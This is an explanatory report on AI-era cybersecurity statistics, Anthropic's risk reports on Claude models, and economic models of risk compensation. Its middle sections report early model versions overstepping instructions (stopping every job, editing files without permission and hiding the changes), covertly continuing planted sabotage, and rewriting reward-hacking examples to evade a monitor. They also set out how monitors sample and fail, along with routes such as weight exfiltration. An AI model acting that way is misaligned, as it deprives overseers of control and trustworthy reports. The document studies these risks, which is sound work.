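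If attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit grows as more flaws are recorded. At 1.4% of the flaws recorded in each year, that would be about 670 for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026 so far.

Over a longer period, the share did fall. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited with the number newly recorded in the same half-year. That ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. But the total still rose. VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. The ratio fell by about 24% between those two half-years, but it would have had to fall by 31% to keep the total level.

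Other counts rose faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) finds that the US government's cybersecurity agency added 324 flaws to its list of exploited flaws by November 27, up from 224 in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports a Google finding that exploitation grew by almost 100%. The three counts cover different things, and better detection can raise any of them, but all three suggest a higher total.

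It is too early to tell how many of 2026's flaws attackers will eventually use. In the first half of the year, the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws was 80 days. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, counted 57,883 records in the first eight months of 2026, so about 40% of the year's records date from September or later. Attackers have had little time to use many of those later flaws.

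The data on early exploitation are more reassuring. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the figures of 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. This is decent evidence that the surge in records had not yet led to more quick attacks. The count doesn't measure damage, though, because it includes each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one website or a million.

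### Recorded flaws are not newly created flaws

A CVE record shows that someone has found and reported a flaw, which may have been in the software for years. If researchers find twice as many old flaws, the number of records doubles without any software becoming less secure. The CVE catalogue also doesn't show how many new flaws programmers and coding agents introduced that year.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in 2026 to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a forecast that also cites structural changes in reporting as a cause. (The forecast, made around the middle of the year, was for about 66,000 records in 2026, and the count in November was already 50% higher.) More organisations may now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the number of records but not the number of exploited flaws. For that reason, Zero Day Clock does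 not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of records. This is sensible, because 50,000 extra records of obscure flaws that no attacker wants would halve the exploited share without making anyone safer.

Publishing a flaw can lower or raise the risk it poses. In 23% of the cases VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, there was evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw by the day its record appeared. Those records warned defenders about attacks that were already possible. The other records may have helped attackers find flaws, and the outcome depends on whether users install a fix before attackers exploit them.

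### Finding flaws and fixing them

Using AI to search for software flaws can lower total harm if defenders fix the flaws before attackers use them. Unlike a refusal by one chatbot, a fix works against every attacker, whatever model they use, and it lasts if people install it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing looks for flaws in important software, and the company keeps a public ledger of those it reports to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after the code. That is a fix rate of about 4%.

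VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, gets 0.6%, and calls the result a staggering failure. This denominator is misleading because it includes findings that nobody has reported to maintainers, who therefore can't fix them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the 37,966 are candidates generated by a model, and that outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.

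The count of 217 fixes is probably also too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products, and that these fixes never appear in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic counted 629 confirmed fixes out of 5,087, or 12%. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes in the eight weeks to November 2, so the increase of 412 in the next four weeks probably came more from record-keeping than from faster repairs.

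Even with the higher number, most of the reported flaws had no confirmed fix. VulnCheck makes a good point that the reports burden maintainers, who have to read each one before they can act on it. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

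If attackers would otherwise have exploited 1.4% of these flaws, the 629 fixes would prevent the exploitation of about nine, and fixing all 5,087 would prevent about 71. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 884 flaws added to its exploited list in 2025, so the programme's visible contribution is still small compared with the world total. The true benefit could be larger, since thousands of products may use the same open-source component.

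Flaws found by AI don't seem unusually dangerous so far. Garrity found evidence that 14 of 1,061 had been exploited, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. VulnCheck's November review found two exploited flaws among 442 credited to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at a 1.4% rate. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because patching worked or because many of the flaws are recent.

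Maintainers need to fix flaws quickly because several people can find the same one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to act before someone else finds the flaw, but if they can't keep up, more flaws will become public before a fix exists.

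### What one developer's safeguards can't reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't monitor its use, block an account or recall a copy, and users can remove the model's trained refusals. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, so attackers who lose access to a closed model can often switch to something almost as good.

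Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI-assisted attacks worldwide use one company's model, and that new safeguards block 27 of them. The company's own total falls by 90%, but the effect on the world's total depends on what the blocked attackers do next:

| What the 27 blocked attackers do | Fall in the company's total | Fall in the world's total |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | 90% | 27% |
| 18 switch to a model with which they succeed half as often | 90% | 18% |
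| 18 switch to an equally good model | 90% | 9% |

Withholding a dangerous ability from the public therefore mainly delays attackers' access to it. With a six-month lag, for example, by October anyone could have downloaded a model that could hack as well as the best ones from April 2026. The safeguards would still have delayed some attacks, and attackers would have needed some effort to switch models. The lasting benefit would have come from the flaws that defenders fixed in the meantime. Anthropic's ledger listed 217 fixed flaws at the beginning of November.

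## Anthropic's risk reports on Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Outsiders had to combine ChatGPT's failure rates with growth in its use to see whether total harm was rising, whereas Anthropic has itself published several ratings of the overall risk from its models.

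A model is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers intend and respects the limits they set. Anthropic judges Claude against a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Alignment is different from competence. A model that deletes the wrong file by accident has made a mistake, while one that ignores an instruction and deletes a file because it is in the way is misaligned.

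Early versions of Mythos Preview did things of this kind. When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job at the company, despite warnings to be careful. Another version found a way to edit files without permission and kept its edits out of the change history. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

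### The mountain guide

Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction with an analogy. An experienced mountain guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and those guides can take them to the most dangerous parts.

Suppose a novice has an accident on one climb in 1,000, and an expert would have one in 4,000 on the same route. If the expert leads climbs that are ten times as dangerous, the rate rises to one in 400. The expert is 75% less likely than the novice to have an accident on any given route, but has 2.5 times as many accidents per climb. Any extra climbs the expert leads would add to the total.

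Anthropic makes a similar claim about Mythos Preview, that it misbehaves less often than earlier models in comparable situations. Expected harm per task also depends on how severe the misbehavior is, so the claim doesn't establish whether that harm fell or rose.

Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability adds risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or badly misunderstands a request, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It also tends to solve problems in ways that an average user wouldn't expect, so someone glancing at its work is less likely to notice that something is wrong. Finally, people can get more done by giving it more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they are tempted to supervise it less closely.

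Better alignment seems to have contributed to the wider use. Anthropic writes that it saw unprecedented reliability and alignment in Mythos Preview and "accordingly" used it broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. By this account, the wider use is at least partly risk compensation. Greater ability must also have driven much of the expansion, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how widely it would have used an equally able but less well-behaved model.

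### Fewer bad actions in tests

The most direct test of reckless behaviour starts a model partway through a difficult task, under time pressure and with no human to ask, where the easiest way to finish would damage something. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily or was otherwise ineffective another 0.5% of the time. Anthropic compared it with models including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and calls both results a significant improvement on all its previous models. The scenarios are designed to provoke destructive actions, so 0.3% is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

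Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, cut each session off just before that point, and had each model continue from there. Mythos Preview was less destructive whichever model's sessions Anthropic used. The size of the difference depended heavily on the choice of sessions, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

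A broader automated audit of about 2,300 investigations per model found improvements on nearly every measure of safety and alignment. Mythos Preview itself and a version of Opus 4.6 scored the results. Letting a model grade its own behaviour is a weakness, though averaging in the other model's scores helps somewhat.

In one set of tests, however, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. External testers gave unreleased versions of Mythos Preview research sessions that already contained small acts of sabotage, to see whether the model would continue them. An early version did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output didn't match its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these figures suggests that Mythos Preview covertly continued sabotage at least 30 times as often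 as Opus 4.6. A model would only face this situation if something else had started the sabotage, and the testers never saw Mythos Preview start any unprompted. But the result shows that "best-aligned" describes an average over many tests, some of which matter more than others for a catastrophe.

A few dozen significant incidents occurred during real use inside Anthropic, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Anthropic attributes the higher rate of incidents mainly to wider use of the model and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in those early versions. The mountain guide example illustrates this pattern, but "a few dozen" is hard to interpret without the total number of sessions.

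The tests also failed to predict these incidents. Anthropic says it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, because its automated audits do not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. A low failure rate in short, simulated tasks is therefore weak evidence about the long, autonomous jobs that better models make possible.

### Attempts and successes

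Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, assesses the risk in two parts. To cause harm, a model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. For a single opportunity:

**chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds**

Multiplying this by the number of opportunities and the damage per success gives absolute risk. Anthropic doesn't put numbers on either part, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one session in 100,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds, which gives one success per million sessions. Its successor attempts harm half as often, but staff supervise it less, so two attempts in ten succeed and the rate is still one per million sessions. If staff also run four times as many sessions, the total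 number of successes quadruples, despite the lower rate of attempts.

The April update considers six ways misbehaviour inside Anthropic could contribute to a later disaster. Mythos Preview could deliberately do poor work on safety research, or tamper with a few important experiments. It could leave security holes in code for future models to exploit, or poison their training data. It could also copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside computer, or run an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's systems.

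Wider internal use gives Mythos Preview more opportunities to misbehave and also makes an attempt more likely, because the model tends to misbehave when it hits an obstacle, and longer, more varied jobs contain more obstacles. The model already works on research, model training and security, so Anthropic says it cannot rule out any of the six risks on the grounds that the model's access is limited.

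Use also provides evidence about how a model behaves. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic addresses this problem mainly by watching how the model behaves in real work. But Anthropic can get this evidence only by exposing itself to the risk.

More autonomous use mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. In April, Anthropic still had people check important results, and it did not rely on Claude alone for any critical part of its research. It expected this protection to weaken as models became more reliable, since staff would have less reason to check them. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's main products and systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From a close reading of the August report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers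 that people no longer do most internal code reviews (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

Automated monitors have to take over much of this work. One monitor described in the August report reads a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools. Another monitor covers more sessions but reads only the model's output. If the first monitor recognised every bad action in its sample, it would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions, but only a 25% chance of catching one that happened once. Sampling is therefore much better at stopping repeated, reversible harm than a single irreversible act, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible harm.

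Staff read about 50 suspicious sessions a week after automated filtering. The filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but Zvi points out that in two cases they also removed most of the real problems. If use of the model doubles and staff still read 50 sessions, the share they read halves.

Anthropic tested part of its training monitoring on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitoring caught about 90% of them reliably enough to flag a severe issue. Mythos Preview then rewrote the detected examples to make them harder to catch. A single rewrite never got an example below the threshold for a severe issue, but with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, Mythos Preview got about 40% of them below it. Anthropic considers the test with repeated attempts unrealistically hard, which is fair, because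 it doesn't give models this kind of feedback. But the results resemble those for prompt injection, where defences that stop most single attempts do much worse against repeated ones.

### Why several weak protections may fail together

The April update lists 21 reasons for reassurance about the six routes to harm. Anthropic rates 11 of them as moderate, 10 as weak and none as strong. The overall rating of "very low" depends on combining these reasons.

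If four protections each fail half the time and their failures are independent, all four fail together about 6% of the time. If they all depend on the same assumption, they could all fail together half the time.

Anthropic's protections do share the assumption that the model can't reliably hide what it is doing. This supports the first half of the method because a model with bad intentions would probably have given itself away during testing, and the second half because monitors would probably notice if it tried to act on them. According to Zvi, the August report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false.

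The assumption still looks reasonable, but less secure than before. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. Earlier models almost never succeeded undetected when they wrote long chains of reasoning, but Mythos Preview did about 3.8% of the time. A technical error also exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that assigned rewards in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. This could have taught the model to make its reasoning look better than its intentions, and Anthropic doesn't know how large that effect was.

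### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk began with a practice report in 2025, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Date of rating | Models | Rating | Main reason given for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | – |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | – |
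| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Greater capability and more autonomous use |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low | Uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |

The risk rose in April because the new model was more capable. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 had argued that the model was too limited in carrying out complex long-term plans to do much harm under the existing safeguards. Two months later the company could no longer argue this, since it thought Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task that the six routes required, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. It also put less weight on the good record of earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than usual.

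Anthropic concluded that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be even riskier, so it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risk low. If each generation doubles both the opportunities for harm and the damage from an average failure, the break-even reduction, which keeps total risk constant, is a 75% fall in failures per opportunity each generation, or more than 98% over three generations.

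The original text of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, said that the company had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, Anthropic weakened this claim to an achievable path to significant improvement, at least on the kinds of failure it had already found in Mythos Preview.

In May, Anthropic judged that its next model, Opus 4.8, did not advance the frontier of capability. The rise in August had a different cause from the one in April. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

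The Next Web describes this as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence, but the incidents were new evidence about how far Anthropic could trust its own reasoning. Uncertainty also raises expected harm. Suppose a company's best estimate is a one in 100,000 chance of disaster a year, but it then decides there is a 10% chance that a key assumption is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The expected risk is now about one in 9,000, or 11 times as high, even though the best estimate hasn't changed.

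Such a rise doesn't mean the models became more dangerous between April and August. If the assumptions were already shaky in April, the earlier rating was too low.

Capability grew over the same months, by an amount that depends on the measure. Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, a gain that Zvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Axios reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

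The August report covers events up to July 15, so its rating doesn't extend to models that Anthropic released later, such as Opus 5.

### A changing scope

The ratings also cover different sets of risks. Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat in February but excluded honest mistakes in April. It included sabotage at other AI developers and within governments in February, left it out in April because few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, and added it back in August. The April rating rose even though it covered fewer routes to harm, which makes Anthropic's claim that risk increased more convincing. The change from April to August is harder to interpret, because the wider scope would raise the total even if nothing else changed.

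Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first to cover the whole company, defines "absolute" risk as the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, and "marginal" risk as what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers. The April update rates both "very low". If five companies each posed the same independent risk, the industry's total would be about five times that of one company, so "very low" must cover a wide range.

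### Contractors without filters

A safeguard can work well and still miss a whole category of use. Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors test Claude and give feedback on its answers. According to The Next Web, drawing on the August report, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so nobody noticed.

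If a classifier stops 95% of the dangerous requests it checks but checks only 90% of them, 14.5% get through, compared with 5% if it checked them all. Even more get through if attackers can find the gap and send their requests there. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

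After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written in those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few exchanges with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

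The review is good evidence that misuse was not widespread, but weaker evidence about a single determined attacker, because a red-teaming job would have been the best cover and staff read only a small part of the red-teaming group. If the 30 conversations they read were a random sample of the 378 flagged ones, and five of the 378 were malicious, the sample would miss all five about two-thirds of the time.

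In a second problem on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

These discoveries led Anthropic to raise an earlier risk rating. In February, it had called the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the risk at the time was "low". The rating rose because the company corrected an omission, not because the model became more capable or was used more. Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

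### How far to trust the ratings

Zvi objects that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so the choice between them is partly subjective. He would lean towards "medium" for misalignment. The vagueness also makes it very hard to track how risk changes over time. If "very low" meant any yearly chance below one in 1,000, the risk could rise 50-fold, from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000, without a change of rating. Adding "but higher than for previous models", as Anthropic did in April, at least shows the direction.

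He also finds an inconsistency in the August report. Anthropic says its arguments probably still support an overall rating of "very low", but it rates one component, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one component. This is a strong objection to "very low", but not to the "low" rating that Anthropic settled on.

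Zvi also objects to the list of routes to harm, which grew to eight in August. Anthropic argues that the routes are representative enough that a good case against each one covers most of the danger. Zvi replies that defences designed around eight known scenarios are poor evidence about a ninth. He has a point, since Anthropic missed the contractor platforms in February and did not foresee how the early versions of Mythos Preview would behave. In April, the company said it did not think anyone deeply understood the full range of such risks.

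Anthropic's record of noticing problems is also mixed. In three incidents, models reached real systems during evaluations, and Anthropic found these only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after similar trouble at OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complains in a letter that Anthropic has not fully answered whether it can affirm that there were no others. This matters because the second half of Anthropic's method assumes that monitoring would catch most attempts.

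Anthropic assigns the ratings itself but has allowed some outside scrutiny. METR, which had access to unpublished material, reviewed the February section on the risk that AI could automate research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating of "very low". This criticism of the argument doesn't imply that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. A METR staff member also looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring and found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

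For the August report, Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. The model judged the section on misalignment candid overall, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, as the model acknowledged. The review was useful mainly because it revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so, according to The Next Web.

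The hardest problem is that nobody can check the ratings against outcomes. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 10% of the days they give a 10% chance of rain, but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these reports assess. Even if the true risk were 5% a year, there would be a 95% chance of a year without one, so we can't tell from such a year whether the risk is "low" or "very low".

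Intermediate steps are easier to check than the chance of a catastrophe, which may remain a matter of judgement. Anthropic could report the number of serious incidents per million agent sessions, the total number of sessions, and the share of planted attempts its monitors catch. These figures would show whether failures are becoming rarer faster than use is growing. Other developers' figures would also help, but The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

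## Economic models of how developers respond to safety gains

Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview more widely partly because the model behaved better. One company's account of one decision doesn't show how much of a safety gain developers usually offset by expanding use. Economists have debated the same question in road safety for half a century, and more recently some have modeled how AI developers might behave.

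### Car safety and the Peltzman effect

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975 and was most confident in his finding that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

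Peltzman argued that drivers had changed their behaviour. When a crash is less likely to kill the driver, some people speed more, which endangers pedestrians and cyclists, whom features such as padded dashboards don't protect. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Peltzman found some evidence that fewer drivers died, but also that more pedestrians and cyclists did, which left total deaths unchanged.

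Drivers would have to become much more reckless to cancel out the benefit of a good safety device. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) cites crash tests in which seat belts cut the risk of death by 45%. Crashes would have to rise by 82% to offset that benefit for occupants (1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82). If crashes rose by 20%, occupant deaths would still fall by 34%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by about 20%.

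Later evidence mostly points to a partial offset. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had relied on trends in published deaths, whereas several other researchers had found substantially fewer deaths among occupants. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes and attributed about 37,000 fewer deaths to the federal standards. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman had reported more. Peltzman accepted some of the criticism of his data. Chicago Booth's summary is that seat belts saved lives, but more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

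Riskier driving seems to offset the benefits of some safety devices more than others. In 2006, Winston, Maheshri and a colleague found that it appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Drivers can feel better brakes on every trip, which may make them quicker to exploit the improvement.

Behavioural responses to safety gains are hard to measure. Crash tests leave out driver behaviour, and police reports cover only drivers who crashed. Careful people are also more likely to wear seat belts, so comparing people who wear them with people who don't overstates how much the belts protect. AI incident databases, like police reports, record failures but leave out the uses that went well.

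The long fall in the American driving fatality rate is weak evidence against Peltzman's claim, though it is a common objection to it. The rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, according to Maheshri and Winston, which adds up to a fall of about 94%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers always return to the same level of risk. But Peltzman was asking whether the rules he studied had sped up the decline, which began more than 40 years before them.

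Even a good estimate for drivers would not apply directly to AI companies. Drivers who speed risk their own lives to save a few minutes, whereas AI developers mostly put other people at risk and may gain a great deal from a more capable system.

### One developer with no rivals

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* models the simplest case, in which a single developer responds to safety work by outsiders. The developer takes the amount of outside safety work, *S*, as given and chooses *C*, an index of how capable its system is and how widely the system is deployed. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe.

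Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Trammell sets the developer's payoff from a catastrophe at zero and its payoff otherwise at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without AI. The developer therefore maximises:

***P* × (*C* + *k*)**

He measures *C* by how much the developer values it, so an extra unit is always worth the same. For the chance of survival, he uses:

***P* = exp(−*C*/*S*)**

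exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. More capability lowers *P*, more safety work raises it, and doubling both leaves it unchanged.

To find the best choice of *C*, compare what a small increase gains and loses. It raises the payoff from survival by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer should keep going until the two are equal, which happens when *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no greater than *k*, any deployment costs more than it is worth, so *C* is zero and survival is certain. Above that point, substituting the developer's choice into the formula for *P* gives:

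***P* = exp(−1 + *k*/*S*)**

The chance of survival falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive. With *k* = 1, it is 100% at *S* = 1, 61% at *S* = 2 and 47% at *S* = 4. The safety work that raises *S* from 2 to 4 makes a catastrophe more likely because the developer responds by tripling *C*. If the developer had kept *C* at 1, the chance of survival would have risen from 61% to 78%.

Safety work reduces how much each unit of *C* lowers the chance of survival, so the developer chooses more *C*. Doubling *S* would let the developer double *C* at the same risk, but the best choice is to double *C* + *k*. Since *k* is fixed, *C* more than doubles when *k* is positive, and *P* falls. If *k* were zero, *C* would exactly double and *P* would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work raises *P* only if *k* is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than a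 catastrophe.

The developer is acting sensibly by its own values, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as *S* goes from 1 to 2 to 4. But other people may put a higher value on the world as it is. For someone who shares the developer's view of AI's benefits but sets *k* at 3, the expected payoff starts at 3, falls to 2.43 and recovers only to 2.83.

### Limits on capability, and why flying became safe

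The model so far assumes that more capability always brings more benefit. Trammell then puts an upper limit on *C*. With a limit of 3 and *k* = 1, the results are the same up to *S* = 4 and very different afterwards:

| Safety work *S* | *C*, no limit | Chance of survival | *C*, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
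| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Once the developer reaches the limit, it can no longer trade extra safety for anything else, so all further safety work raises the chance of survival. The chance of survival follows a U-shape as *S* increases, and doesn't return to its *S* = 2 level of 61% until *S* = 6.

Aviation followed this path. The Wright brothers' prototypes correspond to the top row. Early improvements moved aviation down the table as people began to fly, and later ones made flying safer because *C* was near its limit. In motor racing, by contrast, driving slightly faster can greatly improve the chance of winning. Trammell cites studies of the American NASCAR series that found an especially large offset.

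The sharp turn at *S* = 4 comes from the simplified limit. Trammell expects that in practice the benefits of capability tail off gradually, so that even very safe systems leave a little room for compensation. He also thinks compensation is usually partial, partly because developers take time to respond. Until they do, a safety gain lowers risk by its full amount.

A law could impose a limit that the technology doesn't, but it would have to limit capability or deployment, because a limit on the rate of harm can encourage expansion. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that economists have found this effect in standards that limit harm per unit of output. Suppose a developer's system fails 10 times in a million uses, and the law allows five failures per million uses. The developer could comply by adding 1.67 million uses that fail at a rate of two per million. The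 average would drop to five per million, but total failures would rise from 10 to about 13.

The model also suggests which safety work is least likely to backfire. Trammell favours work that makes medium-capability systems much safer without doing the same for the more dangerous systems that developers are holding back. Developers then have more reason to stay with the medium-capability systems.

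### Training on human feedback

In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Trammell suggests that this training may have encouraged companies to release more capable systems. In his model, that would be an increase in *S* leading to an increase in *C*.

Human feedback could also have increased risk for reasons unrelated to how companies weigh danger. It may have helped developers build more capable systems, a possibility Trammell treats separately. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects capabilities externalities and gives the example of making models more truthful. It recommends that researchers report a method's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety. Feedback also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, which attracts customers whether or not the company worries about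 safety.

All three explanations predict the same history, in which models behaved better and many more people used them. Risk compensation also requires that the company held back a release because of the danger, then went ahead once the model improved. If it held back because customers would have found the product useless, the training expanded use by making the product better. A limit on deployment could preserve the safety gain if the problem is risk compensation, but it would not undo an advance in capability that other developers can copy.

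The argument about human feedback is therefore plausible but unproven. Supporting it would require evidence of what companies were willing to release without the training.

### Competition between developers

Rivals give a developer another reason to trade safety gains for performance. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe, Nicholas Emery-Xu and others have built a family of models in which each competitor trades safety against performance, and better performance raises its chance of winning. Modeling Cooperation, a group that made an interactive version of one of these models, imagines a breakthrough that lets every company align its systems cheaply. Systems would then be safer at any given level of performance. But each company could also raise performance while keeping risk where it was before the breakthrough, and would fall behind if only its rivals did, so competition can cancel the entire safety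 benefit.

This model also has a limit, a level of performance beyond which further gains cost too much. Companies well below the limit can respond to a safety gain by raising performance, but companies already at the limit can't, so for them the safety gain lasts. Modeling Cooperation thinks it highly unlikely in practice that a safety gain would increase total risk. In this model, that happens only if the gain applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins.

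*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that safety gains can backfire in a different model, in which two states race for a decisive strategic advantage. Each state learns more about the technology over time. In every round, it can wait, use the strongest version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, called enmity.

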